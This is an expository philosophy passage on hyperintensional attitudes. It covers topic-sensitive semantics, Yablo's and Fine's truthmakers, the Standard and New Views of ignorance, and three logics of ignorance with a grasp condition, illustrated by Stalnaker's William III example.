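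The theory also doesn't explain why someone who uses both "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" might fail to know that Hesperus is Phosphorus. Such a person can think about everything the sentence is about. Berto suggests that puzzles about names may instead concern guises, the different ways we can think of one thing. Tully and Cicero are the same Roman, so if Caesar brought it about that Tully fell out of bed, he brought it about that Cicero did. Yet he doesn't seem to have brought it about that Tully fell out of bed and is identical to himself, since nobody can bring about the second part. "Brought it about that" therefore seems sensitive to topic but not to guise, though Berto doesn't consider this argument conclusive.

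Two-component semantics therefore explains why an agent misses an equivalent proposition only when the agent lacks a concept. It must be combined with another theory to cover the other two cases, where the reasoning is too hard or one thing has two names.

### Topics made from possible worlds

Two-component semantics treats topics as basic, whereas Lewis and Yablo construct them from possible worlds. Lewis started from questions, which divide the worlds into groups by their answers. "How many stars are there?", for example, groups together worlds with the same number of stars. Yablo allows the groups to overlap, because some questions have several right answers. If a world has one good Italian restaurant on Rembrandtplein and another on Keizersgracht, it belongs to two groups for the question "Where is there a good Italian restaurant in Amsterdam?"

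For Yablo, the topic of a sentence comes from the questions of why it is true and why it is false. Each reason for its truth is a truthmaker and each reason for its falsity a falsemaker, and both are sets of possible worlds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out a version with simple rules. An atomic sentence p has one truthmaker, p⁺, and one falsemaker, p⁻. The rest works like this:

- "Not" swaps truthmakers and falsemakers.
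- A truthmaker for "A and B" combines one for A with one for B, while a falsemaker for either part is enough to make the conjunction false.
- For "A or B" it is the other way round. A truthmaker for either part is enough, and a falsemaker combines one for each part.

Let p be "Mary is eating an ice cream" and q be "John is eating chips". The only truthmaker for p is p⁺. The sentence "p and (q or not q)" has two truthmakers, p⁺ combined with q⁺ and p⁺ combined with q⁻. It is logically equivalent to p, but different things make it true. The same holds for "p or not p", whose truthmakers are p⁺ and p⁻, and "q or not q", whose truthmakers are q⁺ and q⁻.

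Grouping possible worlds into truthmakers and falsemakers doesn't distinguish between impossible atomic sentences. Thomas Hobbes believed he had squared the circle, which is mathematically impossible. "Hobbes squared the circle" and "Daniel Nolan squared the circle", where Nolan is a contemporary philosopher, seem to be about different people's achievements. But neither sentence is true at any possible world, so however we group the worlds, we can't give the two sentences different truthmakers or falsemakers. Two-component semantics can instead assign them different topics.

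That separates the propositions, but it isn't enough to describe what Hobbes believed. No possible world fits his belief about the circle, so on this account he would believe every sentence whose topic he grasps, including that Euclid squared the circle. The same would be true of anyone with inconsistent beliefs.

Lewis's topics cause further trouble in a theory of belief. The philosopher Seth Yalcin represents a person's beliefs as answers to the questions the person is sensitive to. Hawke and colleagues describe two unwelcome results. First, everyone believes every necessary truth that reasoning alone can establish, because the set of all worlds counts as a partial answer to every question. Second, a person could believe that Mary was late and dishevelled without believing that she was late, because they might have an answer to the question of whether she was both but none to the question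 of whether she was late.

In *Topic-sensitive intentional modals without topic algebras*, Kroon (2025) argues that we can simplify Berto's models by deriving topics from the structure of logical space. Kroon accepts that this makes the framework less flexible but argues that it preserves the core principles.

Berto thinks that neither component of a proposition determines the other, and supports this with two stories about a pair of epidemiologists. In one, they are observing John Jackson and Jack Johnson, and the first epidemiologist says, "Either Jackson is infected, or he isn't." The second epidemiologist doesn't know which of the two men is Jackson, so she knows that the sentence is true at every world, but not whom it is about. In the other, the first epidemiologist puts a string of negations in front of "Either John is infected or not", and the second loses count, so she knows what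 the sentence is about, but not whether it is true at every world or at none.

The second story is a serious problem for any attempt to derive truth conditions from topics. If "not" adds no topic, a sentence and its negation have the same topic, although they are never true together. The first story is less decisive. One could reply that the listener doesn't fully know the truth conditions, because she doesn't know whose infection, or lack of it, would make the sentence true. This reply requires that something smaller than a whole world can make a sentence true.

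### Exact truthmakers

Kit Fine's truthmaker semantics uses states, which, unlike possible worlds, need not settle every question. A state is an exact truthmaker for a sentence if it makes the sentence true and is wholly relevant to its truth. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, the state of Franz napping is an exact truthmaker for "Franz is napping". The larger state of Franz napping while Daniel plays backgammon is not, because the backgammon is irrelevant.

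States can fuse into larger states, and Fine lets even incompatible states fuse. The fusion of a table's being square with its being oval is an impossible state. The clauses for complex sentences resemble Yablo's, with states in place of sets of worlds:

| Sentence | A state exactly makes it true if and only if | A state exactly makes it false if and only if |
|---|---|---|
| not A | it exactly makes A false | it exactly makes A true |
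| A and B | it is the fusion of a truthmaker for A and a truthmaker for B | it exactly makes A false or exactly makes B false |
| A or B | it exactly makes A true or exactly makes B true | it is the fusion of a falsemaker for A and a falsemaker for B |

(In a common variant, a fusion of truthmakers for A and B also makes "A or B" true, and a fusion of their falsemakers also makes "A and B" false.)

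Suppose again that Mary is eating an ice cream. The state of her doing so is an exact truthmaker for p. It is not one for "p and (q or not q)", whose exact truthmakers must also settle whether John is eating chips. If seeing that something is so involves seeing an exact truthmaker for it, this would explain why someone who can see Mary but not John sees only that p.

On this theory, p and "not not p" have the same truthmakers and falsemakers. A state makes "not not p" true if and only if it makes "not p" false, which it does if and only if it makes p true. The same reasoning applies to falsemakers. So if belief depends only on a sentence's truthmakers and falsemakers, anyone who believes p also believes "not not p".

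Fine doesn't need to assign topics separately, because he takes the topic of a sentence to be the fusion of all the states that exactly make it true or false. The sentences about Hobbes and Nolan can also differ in content, because an impossible state in which Hobbes squares the circle need not be one in which Nolan does.

Berto argues that Fine needs these impossible states, and that they have a cost. Suppose first that necessary truths have no falsemakers. Let A be "2 is a number", let V be "Vixens are female foxes", and consider "A or not V":

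1. V has no falsemakers, so "not V" has no truthmakers.
2. The truthmakers for "A or not V" are therefore just those for A.
3. A falsemaker for "A or not V" would have to include a falsemaker for A, and there are none.
4. So A and "A or not V" have exactly the same truthmakers and falsemakers, although only the second is about vixens.

Fine can avoid this by giving every sentence a falsemaker. For example, an impossible state in which vixens are male could make V false. But then some states also make it true that Jane is an expert lawyer and false that she is a lawyer. Berto objects that such states misrepresent what it takes for these sentences to be true. A defender of Fine can answer that we still define ordinary entailment using only possible states, and use the impossible ones to track what sentences are about.

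### Which equivalents each theory separates

For awareness logic, the table shows whether someone can explicitly believe one sentence of a pair without the other. For the other theories, it shows whether the two sentences can express different propositions. The letters p and q stand for unrelated atomic sentences that could be true or false.

| Theory | p / p and (q or not q) | p or not p / q or not q | p / not not p |
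|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness logic with any list | yes | yes | yes |
| Awareness logic with lists based on atomic sentences | yes | yes | no |
| Two-component semantics | yes | yes | no |
| Yablo's topics | yes | yes | no |
| Exact truthmakers | yes | yes | no |

Only unrestricted lists distinguish p from "not not p". Hawke and colleagues' theory doesn't, which they consider neither clearly good nor clearly bad because intuitions about double negation are less firm. Two-component semantics and exact truthmakers also identify "p and q" with "q and p", since the order of fusion doesn't matter. Impossible worlds and ordered structures need an extra rule to identify them.

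### When do atomic sentences share a topic?

The rules for fusion determine the topic of a complex sentence from the topics of its atomic parts, but two-component semantics doesn't include an account of where the atomic topics come from. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Igor Douven criticised the theory for this in a 2025 review of Berto's book. The theory is too abstract to determine whether two atomic sentences should have the same topic.

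Berto deliberately leaves open whether a topic is an object, a set of ways things could be with respect to that object, or something else, and the rules are the same in each case. Hintikka's clause also leaves open which worlds are compatible with what Zoe hears, but we can find that out by examining her hearing and her yard. For topics, Berto relies on judgements about whether a remark would change the subject, and these vary with the conversation. Remarks about a triangle's sides and angles are both on topic when people are discussing its shape, but a remark about its angles may be off topic when they are discussing how to measure its sides.

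The theory's predictions depend on which topics it assigns to sentences. If "The triangle has three equal sides" and "The triangle has three equal angles" had the same topic, they would express the same proposition, and nobody could know one without knowing the other. If their topics differ, somebody who lacked the concept of an angle could know only the first. The theory is compatible with both assignments, so an example like this cannot count as evidence for it until we have an independent way to choose between them. Yablo and Fine give more guidance, since they derive topics from what makes a sentence true or false, but they then have to say what the truthmakers of atomic sentences are.

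## What ignorance is, and why it separates equivalent propositions

The pupil with the triangle does not know that its angles are equal, and the child who can add has no view about Fermat's Last Theorem. It is natural to call both ignorant. Philosophers disagree about what ignorance is, and whether it must be hyperintensional if knowledge is depends on the answer.

### Not knowing and lacking a true belief

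On the Standard View, which Le Morvan defends, ignorance is the absence of knowledge. On the New View, which Rik Peels defends, it is the absence of true belief. Kubyshkina and Petrolo (2020), in *What Ignorance Could Not Be*, state the two views like this:

- Standard View: a person is ignorant that p if and only if they do not know that p.
- New View: a person is ignorant that p if and only if they do not have a true belief that p.

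Almost all epistemologists think that knowledge requires true belief. If so, the two views disagree only about true beliefs that fall short of knowledge. Suppose a clock stopped at three o'clock yesterday, and a woman who trusts it happens to look at it at three today. She has a true belief about the time, and a good reason for it, but she doesn't know that it is three o'clock. She is ignorant of this on the Standard View but not on the New View.

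One argument for the New View is that ignorance often excuses people. Silva and Siscoe, in *Ignorance and Awareness*, imagine that your neighbour's house is burning down. If you are ignorant of the fire, we would not normally blame you for failing to help. But if you believed on a hunch that the house was on fire and did nothing, you could hardly plead ignorance. Defenders of the Standard View can reply that not all ignorance excuses. They also give the example of a father who watches football for hours and believes, out of wishful thinking, that his small daughter is playing somewhere safe. He happens to be right, but many people would still call him ignorant.

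Someone who knows that 1 + 1 = 3 is false does not know that 1 + 1 = 3, so the Standard View, as stated above, implies that she is ignorant that 1 + 1 = 3. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* cites several philosophers who deny that this is ignorance, and presents the treatment of false propositions as a crucial difference between the Standard View and the New View. But the New View, as stated above, also implies that she is ignorant of this, since nobody can have a true belief that 1 + 1 = 3.

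The difference depends on whether ignorance is factive, meaning that a person can be ignorant that p only if p is true. Peels holds that it is. The Standard View can include the same requirement, as it does in Silva and Siscoe's formulation, and then neither view counts the woman as ignorant.

Another explanation of the case is that people who know that something is false are not ignorant about it. This explanation and factivity have different consequences when someone has a false belief. Suppose a woman believes that her brother is in Rome, and he isn't. If ignorance is factive, she can't be ignorant that he is in Rome, only that he is not. The other explanation allows that she is ignorant that he is there, because she doesn't know that he isn't.

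We can avoid some of these difficulties by talking about ignorance of whether something is so, which means knowing neither that it is true nor that it is false. The woman who can add is not ignorant of whether 1 + 1 = 3, and the woman with the brother is ignorant of whether he is in Rome.

### Six ways to be ignorant of a truth

Peels distinguishes six kinds of ignorance (summarised in a review of his 2023 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews). In each, there is a truth the person does not believe.

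| Kind | The person's relation to the truth | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Disbelieving | believes that it is false | A woman thinks her brother is in Rome, and is ignorant that he is not. |
| Suspending | has considered it and suspends judgement | A historian examines a genuine letter and concludes that nobody can tell whether it is genuine. |
| Undecided | has not made up their mind | A juror is still thinking about whether the defendant, who is guilty, is guilty. |
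| Unconsidered | has never considered it, but would believe it at once | A cook has never thought about the fact that no onion weighs as much as a horse. |
| Deep | has never considered it, and would need more evidence to believe it | A reader has never wondered whether the number of books on a certain shelf is even, which it is. |
| Complete | lacks the concepts or abilities needed to consider it | Aristotle had no concept of hydrogen, so he could not consider whether water contains it. |

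On the Standard View, there is a seventh kind, true belief without enough support, which covers the father watching football. Some of the six are also disputable. Jago counts readiness to say "yes" as a sign of belief, so he would presumably deny that the cook is ignorant. The review calls the list partly arbitrary. Undecided and deep ignorance differ in whether the person ever began to deliberate. If such differences in history matter, it is unclear why ignorance caused by prejudice isn't a separate kind.

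Complete ignorance matters most here, because it is the kind William III seems to have had about nuclear war. Kubyshkina and Petrolo argue that complete ignorance is not a mental state. Like Williamson, they hold that a person can have an attitude to a proposition only if they grasp it. Aristotle could not grasp the proposition that water contains hydrogen, so he had no attitude to it. The cook and the reader could grasp the truths they are ignorant of, but they have no attitude to them either.

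Kubyshkina and Petrolo object that both views make a bowling ball ignorant of everything, since it knows nothing and has no true beliefs. One could restrict the definitions to beings that are capable of knowledge, but they reply that this makes sense only if ignorance is a mental state, which would rule out Aristotle's ignorance as well. This reply is not very convincing. Blindness is just a lack of sight, yet we call some animals blind and never a stone. Ignorance could similarly be a lack that only thinkers can have.

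If complete ignorance involves no attitude, it can't strictly be a hyperintensional attitude. But we can still apply the substitution test, because it tests operators, and "Aristotle was ignorant whether" is an operator whether or not it describes his state of mind. The test is whether replacing the sentence after the operator with a necessarily equivalent one can change the truth value of the whole sentence.

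### From hyperintensional knowledge to hyperintensional ignorance

Suppose that A and B are necessarily equivalent, and that the pupil knows A but not B. On the Standard View, the pupil is then ignorant that B but not ignorant that A. So if "knows that" is hyperintensional, "is ignorant that" is too.

*Ignorance with(out) Grasping* objects that this argument treats ignorance and not knowing as the same thing, and that the example of 1 + 1 = 3 gives us reason to doubt that they are. The objection is fair against the general principle, but this example does not block the argument. The pupil knows A, so A is true, and so is B, because it is equivalent to A. The argument therefore needs only the weaker principle that anyone who does not know a truth is ignorant of it, which the factive version of the Standard View accepts.

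To block the argument, we need a truth that someone neither knows nor is ignorant of. On the New View, the time is such a truth for the woman with the stopped clock. But the New View supports a parallel argument. The child has a true belief that 2 + 2 = 4 and does not believe Fermat's Last Theorem, so she is ignorant of the theorem but not of the sum. Ignorance is therefore hyperintensional if belief in truths is.

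Silva and Siscoe describe cases that pose problems for both views. Felice, who is afraid of flying, studies crash statistics and learns that the evidence strongly supports the safety of her flight, and that she ought to believe it is safe, but she can't bring herself to believe it. She neither knows nor believes that the flight is safe, yet it seems wrong to say that she is ignorant of this. Joyce knows that Mexico has reported 128,932,753 residents and Myanmar 54,409,800. She deduces that Mexico has more residents if both reports are accurate. Silva and Siscoe argue that forming a belief takes a moment after the deduction, and that Joyce is not ignorant of her conclusion during that moment.

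One view is that to be ignorant of a fact is to be unaware of it. *The Ignorance Dilemma and Awareness-First Epistemology* starts from cases where someone neither knows a fact nor is ignorant of it, and argues that knowledge is only one form of awareness.

If this is right, someone who knows p and has just deduced "not not p" might briefly not know that not not p without being ignorant of anything. So an example of hyperintensional knowledge would not automatically be an example of hyperintensional ignorance. Many examples would still be both. The child, for instance, is surely not aware that Fermat's Last Theorem is true. But we would have to judge each example separately instead of deriving the result from a definition.

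### The argument from William III

*Ignorance with(out) Grasping* therefore gives an argument that does not assume the Standard View. It adapts Stalnaker's example, which was about belief. Teague, in *The Problem of Closure and Questioning Attitudes*, quotes the original passage, where Stalnaker writes that it would "surely be strange" to say that William believed in 1700 that England could avoid a nuclear war, although this follows from his belief that it could avoid a war with France. The entailment runs in only one direction, since a country might be able to avoid nuclear war and unable to avoid a war with muskets. The new argument needs a pair of equivalent propositions, so it uses these sentences:

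- p: England can avoid war with France.
- D: Either England can avoid nuclear war with France, or it cannot.

The argument then goes:

1. William was not ignorant whether p.
2. William had no concept of nuclear war.
3. So William was ignorant whether D.
4. So William was ignorant whether "p and D".
5. But p is logically equivalent to "p and D", because D is a logical truth.
6. So a person can be ignorant whether one proposition is true without being ignorant whether a logically equivalent one is.

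Step 5 holds in classical logic, and step 2 is hard to deny. One might doubt step 1, since England did go to war with France in 1702. This does not show that the war was unavoidable, but we can sidestep the question by letting p be "England is at peace with France", which was true in 1700 and which the king certainly knew. Steps 3 and 4 need more support.

### Can a person be ignorant of a tautology?

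Step 3 is about the whole of D. William was clearly ignorant of whether England could avoid nuclear war, but so are people today who have the concept of nuclear war but too little evidence. Nobody lacks evidence for D, since it is true whatever happens.

If someone had shown William the formula "q or not q", he would presumably have seen that it was true. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* accepts this, and explains that William was ignorant of D because he was in no position to begin the reasoning that leads to it. To take a modern example, a person who has never studied geometry beyond school can tell from its form that "Either the torsion of this curve is zero or it is not" is true, but they don't know what the sentence says about the curve. Likewise, William could have recognised that a sentence expressing D was true without knowing D.

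Step 3 also relies on a connection between two uses of "ignorant". Being ignorant of a concept is like being ignorant of a person one has never met, and Peels distinguishes ignorance of objects from ignorance of truths. So it is a substantive claim that someone who is ignorant of a concept is ignorant of truths that involve it. The Standard View and the New View both support this claim, because William could neither know nor believe D without understanding it.

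Pritchard, in *Ignorance and inquiry*, would probably reject it. He argues that ignorance involves an intellectual failing of inquiry as well as the absence of something like knowledge. No inquiry William could reasonably have made would have told him about nuclear weapons, so on this account he was not ignorant whether D, and the argument fails at step 3. We can repair the argument by replacing William with a defence minister in 1960 who has neglected his briefings so badly that he has no concept of a nuclear weapon. The minister has failed in his inquiries, and the rest of the argument applies to him as it did to William.

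One could also say that William was neither ignorant nor not ignorant whether D, just as neither description seems appropriate for a bowling ball. Step 3 would then be untrue, but closure under equivalence would still fail. "William was not ignorant whether p" would be true and "William was not ignorant whether p and D" would not be, even though p is equivalent to "p and D".

### Does ignorance spread to a conjunction?

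Step 4 assumes that William's ignorance about D extends to "p and D". As a general rule about conjunctions, this is false. Suppose Anna has no idea whether it is raining in Lima. She is still not ignorant about "2 + 2 = 5, and it is raining in Lima", because she knows that the first part is false and therefore that the whole conjunction is false.

William's case is different because he knew that p was true. To avoid being ignorant whether "p and D", he would have had to know either that it was true or that it was false. He couldn't have known that it was false, because it was true. On Williamson's view, knowing a conjunction involves knowing its parts, so if William had known that "p and D" was true, he would have known D. By step 3 he did not know D, so on this view step 4 follows from step 3.

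A shorter argument starts from the premise that someone who can't grasp part of a proposition can't grasp the whole. So someone completely ignorant of a part is also completely ignorant of every conjunction that contains it, even if they know another part is false. The logic of ignorance whether in *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* has this result, because it counts anyone who does not grasp a proposition's topic as ignorant whether the proposition is true. It implies that William was ignorant whether "2 + 2 = 5, and England can avoid nuclear war" is true. This is debatable, since he might have rejected the sentence as soon as he heard its first half, but the argument about p and D doesn't require this result.

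### Redescribing the case with questions

An intensionalist can deny step 3. If propositions are sets of possible worlds, D is the set of all worlds. The proposition that 2 + 2 = 4 is the same set, and William knew that proposition, so he knew D. The intensionalist can then say that William's ignorance was about words or concepts, as Stalnaker says about mathematics. According to Teague, Stalnaker himself was "openly ambivalent" about the example. Teague suggests that this was because Stalnaker's view of belief made it doubtful whether closure under entailment was a problem.

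A more detailed redescription uses Yalcin's idea that beliefs are answers to questions. What a person believes is then a set of worlds together with the question it answers, and a person can believe answers only to questions they can consider. "Can England avoid war?" and "Can England avoid nuclear war?" divide the worlds differently. William could consider only the first, which explains why he had a belief about war but none about nuclear war.

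This works for Stalnaker's original example, but the pair in the new argument is harder to explain. Because p and "p and D" are true at the same worlds, asking whether either is true divides the worlds in the same way. The intensionalist has to add that the longer sentence raises a finer question, about both kinds of war.

| Worlds where England | Group for "Can England avoid war?" | Group for "Which of war and nuclear war can England avoid?" |
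|---|---|---|
| can avoid war, and therefore nuclear war | 1 | 1 |
| can avoid nuclear war but not war | 2 | 2 |
| can avoid neither | 2 | 3 |

Both p and "p and D" correspond to group 1, but they answer different questions. William could consider only the question in the middle column, so he could believe p without believing "p and D".

Two necessarily equivalent sentences can now express different objects of belief, so the intensionalist must therefore accept that belief and ignorance are hyperintensional. The theory still uses sets of worlds as ingredients, but it is close to two-component semantics, with questions in place of topics.

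Teague also argues that the original problem returns for attitudes to questions. A poker player may wonder what hand an opponent has without considering whether the opponent has four aces, although any complete answer to the first question would settle the second. If we modelled wondering as Hintikka models belief, the player would be wondering about both. Similarly, William could wonder which weapons France would use in a war but not whether France would use nuclear weapons, although a complete answer to the first question would settle the second. We can't explain this just by saying that he was not sensitive to the second question, because on Teague's account being sensitive to a question requires having the concepts to consider it. The explanation therefore depends on William's lack of a concept, and we cannot work out which concepts he had from how the questions divide the worlds.

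## Three logics of ignorance with a condition on grasp

As before, let p be "England can avoid war with France" and D be "Either England can avoid nuclear war with France, or it cannot". If the argument about William III is right, he was not ignorant whether p, but he was ignorant whether "p and D". The older logics of ignorance do not allow for this, because they make ignorance depend only on which sentences are true at which worlds. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* takes three of these logics and adds a condition on the topics a person grasps.

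### The ordinary operators

In his 1962 book, Hintikka wrote "the person does not know whether A" as "not KA, and not K(not A)", as Aldini, Graziani and Tagliaferri (2023), in *A Hierarchical Characterization of Ignorance in Epistemic Logic*, point out. In 2004 Wiebe van der Hoek and Alessio Lomuscio published a logic in which this kind of ignorance has its own basic operator, here written Ign-w:

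Ign-w A is true at w if and only if A is true at some world accessible from w and false at another.

A person can also be ignorant of a particular truth. Steinsvold (2008), in *A Note on Logics of Ignorance and Borders*, gave a complete set of axioms for unknown truths, which have this clause:

Ign-u A is true at w if and only if A is true at w and false at some world accessible from w.

This amounts to "A, and not KA". It is factive, since nobody can be ignorant in this sense of something false. It also means that nobody can know they are ignorant of a particular truth, a peculiarity that goes back to the logician Frederic Fitch. They would have to know both that it is true and that they don't know it, but knowing the first would make them wrong about the second.

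The third operator comes from Kubyshkina and Petrolo, who introduced it in 2021 as a way to formalise the New View, on which ignorance is the absence of true belief. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* uses it more narrowly, for people who believe the opposite of the truth:

Ign-d A is true at w if and only if A is true at w and false at every other world accessible from w.

The phrase "other than w itself" allows the same accessibility relation to represent both knowledge and mistaken conviction. The actual world is always compatible with what a person knows, so it is accessible from itself. If A is true at the actual world, A can't be false at every accessible world, so without the exception nobody could be disbelievingly ignorant of anything.

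An example shows how the clauses differ. Zoe can hear the hen in her yard but can't see the yard. The actual world, w2, has a hen and no dog. The only other accessible world, w1, has both a hen and a dog.

| Sentence | True at w2? | True at w1? | Ign-w? | Ign-u? | Ign-d? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| There is a hen | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| There is a dog | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| There is no dog | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |

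The last entry in the bottom row looks wrong. Zoe has no idea whether there is a dog, so she doesn't disbelieve that there isn't one. The clause makes her disbelievingly ignorant of "There is no dog" because the model happens to contain only one other accessible world. If we add a world where there is a hen, no dog and a light drizzle that Zoe couldn't hear, the sentence is true there too, so she is no longer disbelievingly ignorant of it.

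Adding worlds fixes this example but not every example. A sentence that describes the actual world completely is true only there. It is false at every other accessible world, whatever anyone believes, so everybody is disbelievingly ignorant of it. A model where each world is accessible only from itself gives an even stranger result. A person in such a model knows every truth. But since no other world is accessible, the clause for Ign-d requires only that A be true, so this person also counts as disbelievingly ignorant of every truth.

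A more direct approach would be to give belief its own accessibility relation and define disbelieving ignorance as "A, and B(not A)". Being disbelievingly ignorant that there is no dog would then mean falsely believing that there is one, which Steinsvold (2011), in *Being Wrong*, calls being wrong. Zoe doesn't believe that there is a dog, so on this definition she is correctly classed as not disbelievingly ignorant that there is no dog. The definition agrees with that of Ign-d whenever the actual world is not accessible from itself, as is normally the case for somebody with a false belief. *Logics of Ignorance and Being Wrong* (Gilbert, Kubyshkina and colleagues 2021) studies how disbelieving ignorance and being wrong are related, and corrects errors in the original axioms for Ign-d.

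Kubyshkina and Petrolo did not want to define ignorance from belief or knowledge, and they proved that Ign-d can't be defined from K or B. We can see why from two models. The first has a single world, accessible from itself. The second has two exact copies of that world, each accessible from both. The same sentences about knowledge are true in both models. But if A is true, Ign-d A is true in the first model and false in the second, because the extra copy is another accessible world at which A is true. They count this independence as an advantage, but that seems doubtful, since whether people disbelieve something should not depend on how many copies of a world a model contains.

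All three operators are closed under equivalence. Each clause depends on A only through its truth value at w and at the worlds accessible from w, so replacing A with a B that is true at the same worlds doesn't change the result. In each of the three senses, William is therefore ignorant of p if and only if he is ignorant of "p and D".

### The clauses with topics

The new logics use models like those of two-component semantics, where t(A) is the topic of A and g is the whole topic that the person grasps. The clauses become:

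- Ign-w A is true at w if and only if t(A) is not part of g, or A is true at some accessible world and false at another.
- Ign-u A is true at w if and only if t(A) is not part of g, or A is true at w and false at some accessible world.
- Ign-d A is true at w if and only if t(A) is part of g, A is true at w, and A is false at every accessible world other than w.

The resulting systems are HIW ("hyperintensional ignorance whether"), HIU ("hyperintensional ignorance as unknown truths") and HDI ("hyperintensional disbelieving ignorance"). In HIW and HIU, failing to grasp a topic is enough for ignorance. HDI requires grasp for disbelieving ignorance, because nobody can be convinced that Rome is not the capital of Italy without understanding what that means. Someone who doesn't understand it is completely ignorant in Peels's sense, rather than disbelievingly ignorant.

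The clause in HIW follows from Hintikka's definition of ignorance whether if knowledge is topic-sensitive, requiring both truth at all accessible worlds and a grasp of the topic. A person who doesn't grasp the topic of A knows neither A nor "not A", and so doesn't know whether A. The same method doesn't give the clause in HIU if we define ignorance as an unknown truth, "A, and not KA". That definition always requires A to be true, but HIU drops this requirement when the person doesn't grasp A's topic.

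### William's two worlds

The model for William has two worlds, w and w′, both accessible from w. Let q be "England can avoid nuclear war with France", so that D is "q or not q". Both p and q are true at w and w′. There are two topics, b for war and a for nuclear war, and b is part of a. The topic of p is b and the topic of q is a. William grasps only b, so g = b.

At w, the clause for Ign-w works as follows:

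1. The topic of p is b, which is part of g. So William is ignorant whether p only if the accessible worlds disagree about p.
2. They don't disagree, since p is true at both w and w′. So William is not ignorant whether p.
3. The topic of "p and (q or not q)" is the fusion of b and a. Since b is part of a, this fusion is just a.
4. The topic a is not part of b, so William doesn't grasp it. By the first half of the clause, he is ignorant whether "p and (q or not q)".

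The accessible worlds play no role in step 4.

| Sentence | True at w and w′? | Topic | Does William grasp the topic? | Is he ignorant whether it is true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | yes | b | yes | no |
| q | yes | a | no | yes |
| q or not q | yes | a | no | yes |
| p and (q or not q) | yes | a | no | yes |

If William learned what a nuclear weapon was, g would become a, and every entry in the last column would be "no". This is plausible even for q, because he already had the information that England could avoid war with France, and once he had the concept of a nuclear weapon he could see that England could also avoid nuclear war with France.

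The same model works for HIU, because William knows p and does not grasp the topic of the longer sentence. HDI needs a different model, because p is true at w′ in the one above, so William isn't disbelievingly ignorant of p. Suppose instead that England can avoid the war but William is convinced that it can't. Now p and q are true at w and false at w′, and only w′ is accessible from w. William grasps the topic of p, which is true at w and false at the only accessible world, so he is disbelievingly ignorant of p. He is not disbelievingly ignorant of "p and (q or not q)", because he doesn't grasp its topic.

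So HDI separates the two sentences in the opposite direction. William's lack of a concept makes him ignorant of more in HIW and HIU, but in HDI it rules out a kind of ignorance, much as someone who has never heard of chess can't have false beliefs about its rules.

This second model also shows that HIW must be applied with care, because it puts no conditions on accessibility. When William is wrongly convinced that war is unavoidable, only w′ is accessible, so the truth value of p can't differ between accessible worlds. Under HIW, he then counts as not being ignorant whether England can avoid war, although he is wrong about it. Avoiding this result requires adding that the actual world is accessible from itself. The truth value of p then differs between accessible worlds, and William counts as ignorant whether p is true. The addition doesn't affect Ign-d, which already leaves out w.

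### The restricted rule for equivalents

*Ignorance with(out) Grasping* gives axioms for each system and proves them sound and complete, meaning they yield exactly the sentences true at every world in every model of the relevant kind. The systems also have an operator □ for truth at all worlds of a model.

HIW has no separate symbol for grasping a topic, but it can express the idea. For any sentence A, let Ā be the conjunction of "p or not p" for every atomic sentence p in A. If A is "There is a hen and no dog", then Ā is "There is a hen or there isn't, and there is a dog or there isn't". Ā has the same topic as A and is true at every world. The accessible worlds therefore never disagree about Ā, and the only way to be ignorant whether Ā is true is not to grasp its topic. So "not Ign-w Ā" means that the person grasps the topic of A. Writing this as GA, the axioms and rules that matter most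 are:

- Ign-w A if and only if Ign-w (not A).
- If not GA, then Ign-w A.
- If GA, then □GA.
- If A is a theorem, so is "If GA, then not Ign-w A".
- If "A if and only if B" is a theorem, so is "If GA and GB, then Ign-w A if and only if Ign-w B".

The last rule is the restricted rule for equivalents. The ordinary logic of ignorance whether has the same rule without the condition "If GA and GB". With that condition, we can't derive that William is ignorant whether p if and only if he is ignorant whether "p and D", because he doesn't grasp the topic of D.

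A logic of knowledge usually includes the principle that someone who knows A and "If A then B" also knows B. HIW has no operator for knowledge, so its axiom about inference is instead that a person who is not ignorant whether A, whether "If A then not B", or whether "If B then A", is not ignorant whether B. Suppose Anna takes A to be true. She can then work out whether B from "If A then not B", because B is false if that conditional is true, and true if it is false. If she takes A to be false, she can work it out from "If B then A" in the same way. The axiom needs no extra condition on grasp, since nobody can settle the conditionals without grasping the topics of both A and B.

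HIU expresses grasp in the same way, with Ign-u in place of Ign-w. HDI can't do this because Ā is true at every world. As long as some other world is accessible, nobody is disbelievingly ignorant of Ā, whether or not they grasp its topic. HDI therefore includes G as a basic operator.

The main rule of HDI is that when "If A then B" is a theorem, anyone who is disbelievingly ignorant of B is also disbelievingly ignorant of A, provided that A is true and the person grasps A's topic. Suppose it is raining and windy, and Anna is convinced that it isn't raining. She is disbelievingly ignorant that it is raining, and therefore that it is raining and windy. When A and B are equivalent, the rule applies in both directions, so a person who grasps both topics is disbelievingly ignorant of both or of neither.

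The completeness proofs use models with only two topics, one for the atomic sentences whose topic the person grasps and one for the rest. Two are enough because a person grasps a fusion if and only if they grasp each part of it. So although a model can have an elaborate structure of topics, the only part of that structure that affects which formulas are true is which atomic sentences have topics the person grasps. An awareness logic with lists based on atomic sentences could use the same axioms. The case for topics over such lists therefore has to rest on something other than the axioms, such as the point that people who share no language can grasp the same topic.

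### Logical omniscience restated

Logical omniscience is normally a problem about knowledge and belief. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* restates it as the claim that a person who is not ignorant of something is not ignorant of any of its consequences, and considers three principles:

- Entailment: if A entails B, anyone who is not ignorant of A is not ignorant of B.
- Logical truths: nobody is ignorant of a logical truth.
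- Equivalence: if A and B are logically equivalent, anyone who is not ignorant of one is not ignorant of the other.

The table shows which principles hold in the ordinary logics and in the new ones.

| Logic | Entailment | Logical truths | Equivalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ignorance whether | fails | holds | holds |
| Ordinary unknown truth | fails | holds | holds |
| Ordinary disbelieving ignorance | fails | fails | holds |
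| HIW | fails | fails | fails |
| HIU | fails | fails | fails |
| HDI | fails | fails | fails |

The entailment principle fails even in the ordinary logics, although Hintikka's clause makes knowledge closed under entailment. It fails because people are not ignorant of things they know to be false. Anna, for instance, was not ignorant whether "2 + 2 = 5, and it is raining in Lima" is true, but she was ignorant whether it is raining in Lima, which the sentence entails. With unknown truth and disbelieving ignorance, the sentence only has to be false, because nobody can be ignorant of a falsehood in either of these senses, but a falsehood can entail a truth of which one is ignorant.

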